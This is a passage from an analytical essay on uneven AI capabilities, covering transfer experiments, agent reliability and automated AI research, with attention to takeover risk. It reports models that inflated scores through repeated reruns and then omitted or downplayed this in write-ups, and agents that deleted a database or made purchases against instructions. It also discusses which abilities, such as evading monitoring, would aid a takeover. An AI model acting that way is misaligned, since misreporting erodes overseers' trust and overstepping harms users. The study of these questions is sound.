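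A model can also fail at easy versions of a task it usually does well. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle that was one move from completion, it made several wrong moves and failed to solve it. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably never seen a puzzle that started so close to completion. The model was tiny and learned by imitation instead of RL, but an RL environment whose tasks all start from similar situations could leave the same kind of gap.

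### Redwood's comparison

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in early 2026 how much further ahead AI is on easily checked work. It compared 50% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood put the horizon between a month and several years. That was roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's standard set of tasks, though Redwood had expected it to be only four times as long. Redwood put the horizon for randomly chosen work inside AI companies at two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which makes it 40 to 60 times shorter than for the easily checked tasks.

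Redwood reports that the horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, so at that pace METR's tasks would trail the easily checked ones by about 15 months, and company work would trail them by about 20 months. These delays are short, but they would hold only if AI kept improving at the harder work at the same pace. Redwood thinks AI agents' judgement and taste are improving substantially more slowly than their other abilities.

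When a task is easy to check, developers can use the check to train the model, and the model can use it on the job by writing its own tests, fixing whatever fails, and repeating this until its budget runs out. Redwood thinks models perform much worse on tasks that only their developer can check than on tasks they can check themselves. The further drop, to tasks that are hard for anyone to check, seems much smaller. If that is right, much of the advantage of easily checked tasks comes from feedback during the work, and more training alone won't restore it on a job that gives the model no feedback.

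Redwood's own trials are consistent with this. On two large software projects, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a research task, improving an already well-optimised AI method, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. These figures are one researcher's rough estimates, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

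### One failure at a time

According to Mechanize's guide for prospective engineers, one engineer is responsible for each task and typically spends about a week on it. The engineer usually starts from something that leading models do badly, designs a task around it, and writes a grader that combines software tests with a list of criteria for an AI judge. The engineer spends most of the week checking that the failures are the model's fault. Mechanize is happy with a task if, for example, the model failed because it settled an unclear requirement by itself when it should have asked the people it was working for. If the model failed because the grader expected a name the model couldn't have known, the engineer has to fix the grader.

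In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) takes this account as evidence that progress comes "one patch at a time", and doubts that companies have the data for AI systems to practise most other work. But patching could cover more work than that phrase suggests. The MIT study of ordinary work drew on 6,648 workplace tasks. If each needed ten environments and each environment took one engineer a week, about 1,300 engineers could build them all in a year. But they couldn't build an environment for a weakness that nobody has found (KataGo's went undiscovered for three years) or for work that nobody knows how to grade.

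AI systems already help build training environments. Mechanize uses them for part of the process. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes an AI agent that made 1,827 environments with tasks that are "hard to solve but easy to verify". One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. The agent collects the data, writes the tools, and creates an easy task with a program that checks the answer. It then makes the task harder step by step. In *SynthTools* (2025), Castellani, Ye and colleagues used language models to produce 79,925 checkable tasks in 6,800 environments. At Mechanize's pace, that would take about 1,600 engineers working for a year, though Mechanize's tasks are probably much more demanding.

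Using AI to build environments makes them cheaper, but it doesn't remove the preference for work that is easy to check, and an AI builder's weaknesses can carry over into the grader. A model that doesn't recognise when a chart is too crowded will not write a grader that penalises crowded charts. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there were already many useless environments built around buggy, AI-written copies of websites.

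Reinforcement learning can train models on some hard-to-check work because judging the work is easier than producing it. Most people can tell a good story from a dull one, even if they can't write a good one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used this difference to train models on creative writing, without human ratings or a stronger model to learn from. Human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and larger models improved more.

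### The dispute over transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks that a model did not practise. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Redwood's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued about how much transfer occurs.

Patel thinks models became good at code because experts spent years turning their judgement into training data and environments. No similar data or environments exist for running Google or getting a bill through Congress, and nobody can put Congress in a software container and replay it 64 times. He compares a model without such training to a brilliant recent graduate who is put in charge of negotiating with Iran and wouldn't know what to do.

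Greenblatt thinks the graduate's performance would depend on how long they had to learn. He expects a person who picks up new fields quickly to do a pretty good job, given time to practise and talk to people, because he thinks most fields are fairly shallow. He also thinks developers can train a model to learn this quickly by putting it through a huge number of different environments, where it has to work out what is going on with limited resources and mistakes leave it worse off. The model could then start at the chipmaker TSMC without knowing the job and learn it there.

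His best example is unfamiliar code. He estimates that a leading model can spend an hour on a large codebase and understand it about as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 perhaps understood a codebase as well as a person would after one day. Epoch AI later found that the newest models gain almost as much as people from practice at an obscure board game. This supports his view but doesn't establish whether RL produced that ability.

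Greenblatt also points out that models have become much better at hard-to-check work such as essays, and that it is difficult to name a field where they have improved little since GPT-4. This is true, but it is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems, because essays could have improved even if practice at code didn't help. Models have also become larger, and developers train them directly on writing, using human ratings and AI judges. Redwood's own observation that taste doesn't carry over well between fields supports Patel's view.

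Patel also objects that developers couldn't tell whether a skill had transferred to running a business or negotiating a trade deal, since they can't test these in a simulation. Greenblatt would test for transfer by keeping some environments out of training and trying the model on unfamiliar real tasks that last a few days. That should work for a shop, but it is less convincing for a legislature, where one mistake can rule out a second attempt. This also limits what a model could learn there, because learning on the job works only where the job allows mistakes. A new engineer at TSMC can ruin a few test wafers and try again, but a lobbyist who offends a committee chair may not get another meeting.

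### What experiments have measured

Several experiments from 2026 measured transfer directly, mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones:

- *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a model to fix software issues and tested it on codebases that the training had left out.
- Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved no programming. A companion study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), adds its scores on other tests.
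- Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a model to shop on a simulated website and tested it on simulated household tasks.
- Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model either on mathematics with an automatic check or on conversation with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

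| Practice | Gain on the practised kind of task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software issues | +8.3 points | +7.8 in unfamiliar codebases |
| Office work | +17.5 | +5.8 and +2.8 on two software tests |
| Simulated shopping | +23.6 | −15.0 on household tasks |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | +8.2 | +24.4 on coding, +25.6 on conversation |
| Conversation with a reward model | +56.9 | +7.6 on mathematics, +23.8 on coding |

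Practice at fixing software carried over almost completely to unfamiliar software. Practice at office work carried over much less to programming, and that result comes from a single training run at Surge AI, which sells training data. The transfer is still interesting because the office tasks contained no programming. Surge AI's researchers think the model learned a way of working, including keeping track of the goal and checking the result.

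Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, found something similar when they trained a much larger model on 1,700 coding tasks. Before training, its failed attempts on one test typically met 86% of the requirements. On the tasks it solved only after training, it no longer dropped requirements or tested only the cases it had already handled. It also completed 5 of 20 projects of a length it had never practised, up from 1 before training. Habits like these would help in almost any job, but they help most when a model already knows nearly everything it needs, and they wouldn't teach it what a particular committee chair wants.

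Practice can also do harm. In the shopping experiment, training on one narrow environment cut the model's success at household tasks by more than half. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the web pages, so that the model had to pick out what mattered, the drop shrank by almost half. They also found that training on an abstract box-pushing puzzle preserved other skills better than training on a realistic household simulation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that RL in varied AI-made environments improved scores on unfamiliar tool-use tests, whereas RL on code and search alone did not. Variety therefore seems to matter more than realism, which favours Greenblatt's plan of training on a very wide range of environments.

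Training in some fields may still do little for others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science but very little to abstract logic. It attributes the difference to how much of each field appeared in the model's pretraining text. If that is right, training in other fields would help least with tasks that are rare in that text.

### A result that would decide it

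Neither side disputes that some transfer happens, so the useful quantity is how much of the benefit of direct practice a model gets without it:

transfer share = (gain from practising other things) / (gain from practising the skill itself).

Yin and colleagues found that practising conversation raised a model's mathematics score by 7.6 points, 93% of the 8.2 points it gained from practising mathematics directly. Practising mathematics raised its conversation score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9 it gained from practising conversation. So in this experiment, skill carried over much better from hard-to-check work to easy-to-check work than the other way round, but developers have mostly started with easy-to-check work. The model was small and had no previous training as an assistant, so part of its gain in conversation may just be learning to answer questions at all.

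A decisive version would use a leading model and a skill like negotiation. Developers would train two copies on the same broad mixture of environments, but leave everything that resembles negotiating out of one copy's mixture. Both would then negotiate with real people for real stakes. If Greenblatt is right, the share should be close to 100%, and should rise as the mixture gets broader. If progress comes from patches, the share should stay near zero however many other environments the developers add. A share around 45% would mean that unpractised skills keep improving, but stay well behind until someone trains them directly.

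A developer could also run a cheaper test. Mechanize requires a written explanation of why leading models fail each of its tasks. The developer could train a model on half of these failures and check whether the other half also became rarer. No leading developer appears to have published results from either test.

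## Will customers' demand for reliable agents close the gaps?

Someone has to pay to train agents, whether skills carry over from one job to another or developers have to train each skill separately. Businesses would pay a great deal for an agent that could do a job unsupervised, which gives developers a reason to find and fix whatever makes agents fail.

### What the last few per cent are worth

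An agent that fails one time in three can save money, but only if a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes $100 of an employee's time, an agent attempts it for $5, and checking the result costs $30. The checker catches every failure, and the employee then does the task from scratch. If nobody checks, each failure costs the firm $1,000 in refunds and repairs. With a success rate of p, the expected cost per task is

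with a checker: 5 + 30 + 100(1 − p)

without a checker: 5 + 1,000(1 − p)

| Success rate | Cost with a checker | Cost without | Saving if the firm picks the cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | $68 | $335 | $32 |
| 90% | $45 | $105 | $55 |
| 99% | $36 | $15 | $85 |
| 99.9% | $35 | $6 | $94 |

Raising the agent's success rate from 67% to 90% is worth $23 per task, while raising it from 90% to 99% is worth $30. The second gain is worth more because the firm can drop the checker once the agent succeeds more than 96.7% of the time. If an unchecked failure cost $100,000, the firm would have to keep the checker until the agent reached 99.97%.

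The gap that keeps a human expert involved can be small. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, painstaking summaries of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days instead of about twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. The work still needed an expert, even though those two shortcomings caused less than 1% of the errors.

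Mollick calls such problems "reverse salients", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems who noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, so a weakness can last for years and then disappear suddenly. His main example is presentations. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. When Google's image generator became good enough in late 2025 to draw each slide as a picture, the ability to summarise became much more useful.

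Mollick suggested that memory and real-time learning might be the next bottlenecks. Within about a year, the newest models had made progress at learning Epoch AI's board game, which fits his account.

Google's deal with Mechanize, which makes training environments, also fits. In August 2026 the two companies were discussing more than $1.5 billion for a licence and some of the staff, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. That would be about $43 million per employee, and investors had valued the whole company at $500 million earlier in the year. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Google has since completed the deal. A co-founder and more than a dozen engineers moved to Google DeepMind. Mechanize specialised in software engineering, where some of Google's recent models had done poorly, so Google was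 paying to fix a weakness that its customers could see.

### How often agents fail

Stanford HAI found that agents failed roughly one in three attempts in early 2026. The figure comes from structured benchmarks, not from agents' work in companies. One of the benchmarks, OSWorld, tests agents on tasks in ordinary desktop software. The best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, while computer science students scored about 72%.

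By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on a corrected version of the test and the best agent had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Within a year, the failure rate had fallen from one in three to between one in seven and one in ten, and the best agents now do better than the students did on the original test.

The newer OSWorld 2.0 is harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores depend heavily on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it. (Anthropic modified the tasks for this run, so it isn't comparable with Astra's.) A customer who wants to do without the checker needs the score without partial credit to be high.

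Some failures are caused by errors in the test. An audit of the airline part of τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys.

### Is reliability rising more slowly than accuracy?

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, which a buyer needs to know. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always fails at the same 20% and the other fails at random. The buyer can give the first agent's 20% to people, but someone has to check everything the second agent does.

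*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), measured this difference. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes and failures, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's confidence matches its results.

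For a task on which a share p of the attempts succeed, they define consistency of outcome as

(2p − 1)².

Rabanser and colleagues chose a measure on which a more accurate agent doesn't automatically look more reliable. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score 0.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks over 24 months of releases, but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

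By this measure, reliability has clearly lagged behind accuracy, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference, because a reliability score that starts at 0.69 can rise by at most 0.31. The agent at the top of the table falls short of a perfect reliability score by 0.13, which is 58% less than the bottom agent's shortfall of 0.31. Its failure rate is 70% lower (25% against 83%).

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss an earlier version of the study in their post *New Paper*. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they don't believe a straight-line projection, which they concede would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They also think that agents acting alone where the stakes are high need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stops being a concern, and that language models aren't on course to reach that.

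Agents' clearest weakness is that they often can't tell when they have failed. The tracker measures how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. The 15 agents got between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate of them got only 54%. An agent attempting a takeover would have the same trouble deciding which of its steps to check. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may be better.

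### What holds companies back

Customers worry about reliability. In an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Some firms also seem to have become more cautious about letting agents act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Differences in who answered may explain much of the drop, but it is hard to reconcile with rapidly growing trust.

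Companies have other problems that a more reliable model wouldn't solve. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites research in which 85% of large firms were working on agents but only 5% had one in use that brought a meaningful return. Rike and Buchanan think this has little to do with the quality of the models. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. A firm that doesn't know what it wants from an agent won't pay much for a better one, so slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly the technical gaps are closing.

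### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Self-driving cars are a good test of how long commercial pressure takes to produce reliability, since the potential profits were large and obvious from the start. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, calls the process a "march of nines". He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

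Computer use has improved at a similar rate. Scores on OSWorld rose from 66.3% to 86.0% in about eight months, which cut failures by a factor of 2.4. At that pace, failures fall tenfold every 21 months, and Claude Fable 5's successors would reach 99.9% in about 2030. This estimate is rough because the later score comes from the corrected test, which may have been easier. The tasks are also short; the students took a median of about two minutes. An eight-hour working day contains 240 two-minute tasks, and an agent that gets each one right 99.9% of the time would complete them all without a mistake on 79% of days.

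Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Karpathy recalls a flawless ride in one of its cars around 2014, but the company didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Its paid trips in California then grew quickly, from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. By then Waymo had roughly 2,500 cars and 450,000 trips a week across the United States.

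Waymo's safety record looks very good. Up to September 2025, the company counted 8 crashes between vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 198 over the same distance in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures. Its cars also operate mostly in good weather, and people at a remote site can take over if a car gets into difficulty. So commercial pressure worked, but it took more than a decade for one well-defined job.

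Office agents should be easier to develop than driverless cars in some ways. They can practise in simulation without endangering anyone, and they can earn money long before they are reliable because customers can check their work, whereas a driverless car that needs a person behind the wheel saves no money. However, Karpathy argues that serious software needs to be just as reliable, since one mistake can expose millions of people's private data. Agents also have thousands of jobs to learn instead of one. Waymo's history suggests that a product can seem stuck at the demonstration stage for years and then expand very quickly, so slow progress with agents would be weak evidence that they will stay unreliable.

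### Where the money doesn't go

Customers pay to close the gaps they run into. The Go program KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones seldom came up in ordinary games, so its users had little reason to pay for a fix. Banks need agents that withstand fraud, so they will pay for protection against criminals' tricks. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a trick that only someone trying to stop a takeover would think of.

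Checking can also be cheaper than repairing. If a check cost $5 instead of $30 in the example above, raising the agent's success rate from 90% to 99% would be worth only $9 per task instead of $30. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code. Errors that users can catch by checking could therefore persist for years in a very profitable product. But they might still hinder a takeover, since an AI system acting against people's wishes couldn't ask them to check its plans. It would need help from other AI systems, or from people who didn't know what they were helping with.

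Customers have no obvious reason to pay for some of the abilities a takeover might need. Nobody wants an office agent that evades its own monitoring or copies itself to a server its owner doesn't control. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Customers pay to prevent such behaviour, and the newest models in the Princeton study broke fewer rules than the older ones.

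Related skills sell well, however. Security firms pay for AI that can break into a network unnoticed, so that they can test their clients' defences. Cloud customers want agents that can set up servers and keep them running, and sales departments want agents that can persuade people. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in computer use, software engineering and cybersecurity. An agent with these skills would have less left to learn before it could escape its own monitoring.

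Reliability on long tasks is probably the most valuable improvement. A company that wants an agent to run its supply chain for a month without supervision needs one that can plan, notice when the plan is failing, and recover before the damage spreads. Carlsmith calls these abilities agentic planning, and the 2026 models' weakness in them was one of the better reasons to doubt that those models could take over.

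## Could AI systems research away their own weaknesses?

Customers pay to fix the weaknesses they run into, which leaves many that no one pays to fix. An AI system that could do AI research might fix those itself. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system with only one of the six superpowers he lists, intelligence amplification, could use it to get the other five, including persuasion and strategy. It would make itself somewhat more intelligent, use the added intelligence to find further improvements, and repeat.

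That argument depends on the assumption that the missing skills come with general intelligence, but a newer version doesn't. In the newer version, AI companies first automate AI research, then set the automated researchers to work on whatever AI still does badly, one weakness at a time. Mechanize's engineers already work this way, but an AI company could run thousands of copies of an automated engineer, day and night. Toner treats this as a standard example of the view that jaggedness will go away, and acknowledges that the view might be right.

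### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt gave estimates for this argument in an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He expects AI systems to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median guess is that this would produce as much progress in one year as the recent pace would in four or five. His median date for systems that beat all humans on the job, in work as different as chip manufacturing and Texas politics, is about 2033. But he says that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect such systems probably within a year.

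Those statements are compatible, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with full automation in 2029, 2031 or 2040. The second milestone follows four years later in the first future and six months later in the other two. The median dates for the two milestones are then 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the most likely wait is six months.

A company couldn't build five years' worth of data centres in one year, so better algorithms would have to make up for the missing compute. Greenblatt thinks this would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms supplied 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the best models gained each year. At that rate, four to five years of overall progress would take seven to nine years' worth of algorithmic progress, which is similar to Greenblatt's figure.

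If Greenblatt is right and weak spots improve along with everything else, most gaps would close quickly. A task ten points behind on Epoch's index lags by almost nine months at the recent pace, but only about two months at four or five times that pace.

Greenblatt also thinks it is unusually easy to train AI models to do AI research. A model can practise by training much smaller models on a few chips, and each attempt produces a score. A researcher trying to double training speed can see when the job is half done, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements also tend to add up instead of interfering with one another. He thinks the field depends less on deep theory than mathematics does and more on good intuition about experimental details. He expects models to struggle most with decisions about the largest experiments, because a company gets only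 a few tries at those.

A related drawback of practicing on small models is that some methods help only in large training runs. Past progress in algorithms may therefore look bigger than it would have been with constant compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this weakens forecasts of very fast progress, but probably not by much, because AI companies likely measure their algorithms every few months and training runs grow little between measurements.

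### Reed's case for waiting

Reed accepts that AI systems may soon automate AI research. He leaves aside the better-known doubts about whether a shortage of compute or of easy discoveries would slow them down. His argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* is that even very fast AI research, done inside a data centre, wouldn't produce systems that are superhuman at everything:

- Getting good at most things takes practice.
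- AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most things, and usually nobody else has it either.
- Simulations can't supply the missing data.
- Superintelligence in most fields other than coding must therefore wait until companies have deployed AI throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated lab to produce systems that keep improving on the lab's own tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure. He also tells readers to discount his argument considerably, because he would like it to be true.

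Reed points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to work as a lawyer. Practice clearly helps, and it explains why models are so good at code. But skills can also improve without direct practice. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, practice at mathematics also improved a small model's conversation, though less than practising conversation did. Models therefore need direct practice to be the best at a skill, but need it less to be merely good, which may be enough when their opponents aren't the best either.

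**Missing data.** The internet has plenty of writing about most tasks but few records of how people did them. A program is itself the product of a programmer's work, but a biography of a president leaves out nearly everything a person would have to do to win an election. Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He argues that making models learn more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples.

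Claude Fable 5.2's newsletter business is a partial counterexample. There is surely no large archive of people founding newsletters about upcoming park and water projects, yet the model got as far as writing the first issues, so it must have combined things it had learned elsewhere. But Mollick ended the experiment before the model had to keep any customers, the stage where Reed would expect it to fail.

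Reed argues that a lab couldn't use simulation to fix an AI system's weaknesses, partly because automated researchers can't tell whether a system is improving at a task they don't understand. He notes that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, the people who maintain the code would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Grading would presumably be even less reliable in politics.

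Greenblatt answers that practice needn't look much like the real job. He suspects that a random sample of the environments used to train Claude Mythos would look very different from how people use it, and that transfer and a little real-world data make up for the difference. The experiments on transfer, in which variety seemed to matter more than realism, support him. But neither his argument nor the experiments solve the problem of grading. A lab that trains an AI to negotiate in many simulated environments still needs a way to tell whether it negotiates well.

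Reed's other reason, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people reveal what they want only when they act on it, by buying a product or voting for a candidate. Until then the data don't exist, however intelligent the simulator is. This is convincing for a restaurant or an election campaign, but it applies much less to skills such as breaking into a computer or finding an error in one's own work, where the outcome doesn't depend on the preferences of millions of people.

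Even if all the premises hold, the delay may be short, because companies are already deploying AI widely. One reader replied to Reed that firms would start with the industries where deployment is easy, and that models would learn to generalise from those. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get the data, or build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be slow and expensive, but it could begin years before anyone had fully automated AI research.

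### Learning on the job

Greenblatt expects that automated researchers could develop a system that learns efficiently enough to pick up each job soon after starting it, so it wouldn't need the data in advance. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could build such a system, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test whether one learning method is better than another. He says the data centre wouldn't have the range of problems that evolution had.

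Reed wrote this in May 2026, and evidence from later that year counts against it. Between July and the end of the year, the best models went from learning little at Epoch AI's board game to gaining almost as much from practice as people do. A single board game was enough to tell good learners from bad ones, and developers improved their models' learning without first deploying them in every industry.

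But a cooperative card game is an easy test, because its rules never change and a player can start again after losing. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays it so rarely that he has weeks to plan each time, yet his plans usually fail within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected. A system that learned as fast as a person would have the same trouble in its first game, and it would do better in its tenth if it got the chance to play that many.

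### Faster progress at what AI already does well

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from tasks with a clear score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, some of them for as long as eight days. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list Prime Intellect's work among several cases where agents beat a human baseline. Claude Fable 5 also set a record for quickly training a network to recognise small images, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. (Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its point.)

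AI systems have begun helping to train models that companies sell. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's account that one of its models handled the later stages of training another, working from a fairly vague instruction. Kirgis and colleagues add that OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks, but didn't mention it in the 81-page technical document that came with the model.

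After studying the overall effect at Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

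The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Incremental work often means improving a known score, which suits AI systems well. Anthropic also said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

All of these findings concern strengths, or at least don't separate strengths from weaknesses. They show that the process Bostrom's argument relies on has begun, but not that anyone has directed it at the gaps. Faster progress at well-specified tasks would widen the gaps if everything else improved at the old pace.

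### Research judgement is itself a weak spot

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The paper points out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering. Two studies from 2026 instead tested the whole process, and both found that the models fell short.

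Owen and Bye at Epoch AI tested something close to what a system would have to do to fix itself. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. The systems had to match a human invention, which neither had seen, that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

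Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This supports Reed's worry about grading, because a researcher that mistakes luck for progress, or passes it off as progress, can't be trusted to judge whether its successor has improved.

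Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training, but neither matched it. GPT-6 Astra got its best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the models had difficulty both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of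 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without human help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study.

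The agents' own AI reviewing tool did rather well. Over about fifteen rounds, it never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. If AI systems can recognise good research before they can produce it, developers could use that judgement to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the tool would have recognised a good one.

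Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a known score. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one particular model or harness.

Both studies therefore concern the weakness that is most damaging to the bootstrapping argument. To research away its weaknesses, a system has to choose a promising approach, notice when it isn't working, and report the outcome honestly. AI systems lacked these abilities in mid-2026. Bostrom's system starts out good at improving AI, whereas real systems have so far been good only at the engineering half of that work.

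AI systems can already help by building the training environments and running the experiments while human researchers pick the weak spot and judge the results. AI systems may soon be able to do the human part as well. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Greenblatt suggests training on a company's real research, since it often becomes clear afterwards which experiments were worth running. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure. The models that failed these two tests are no longer the best, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

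### How much has to wait for the world?

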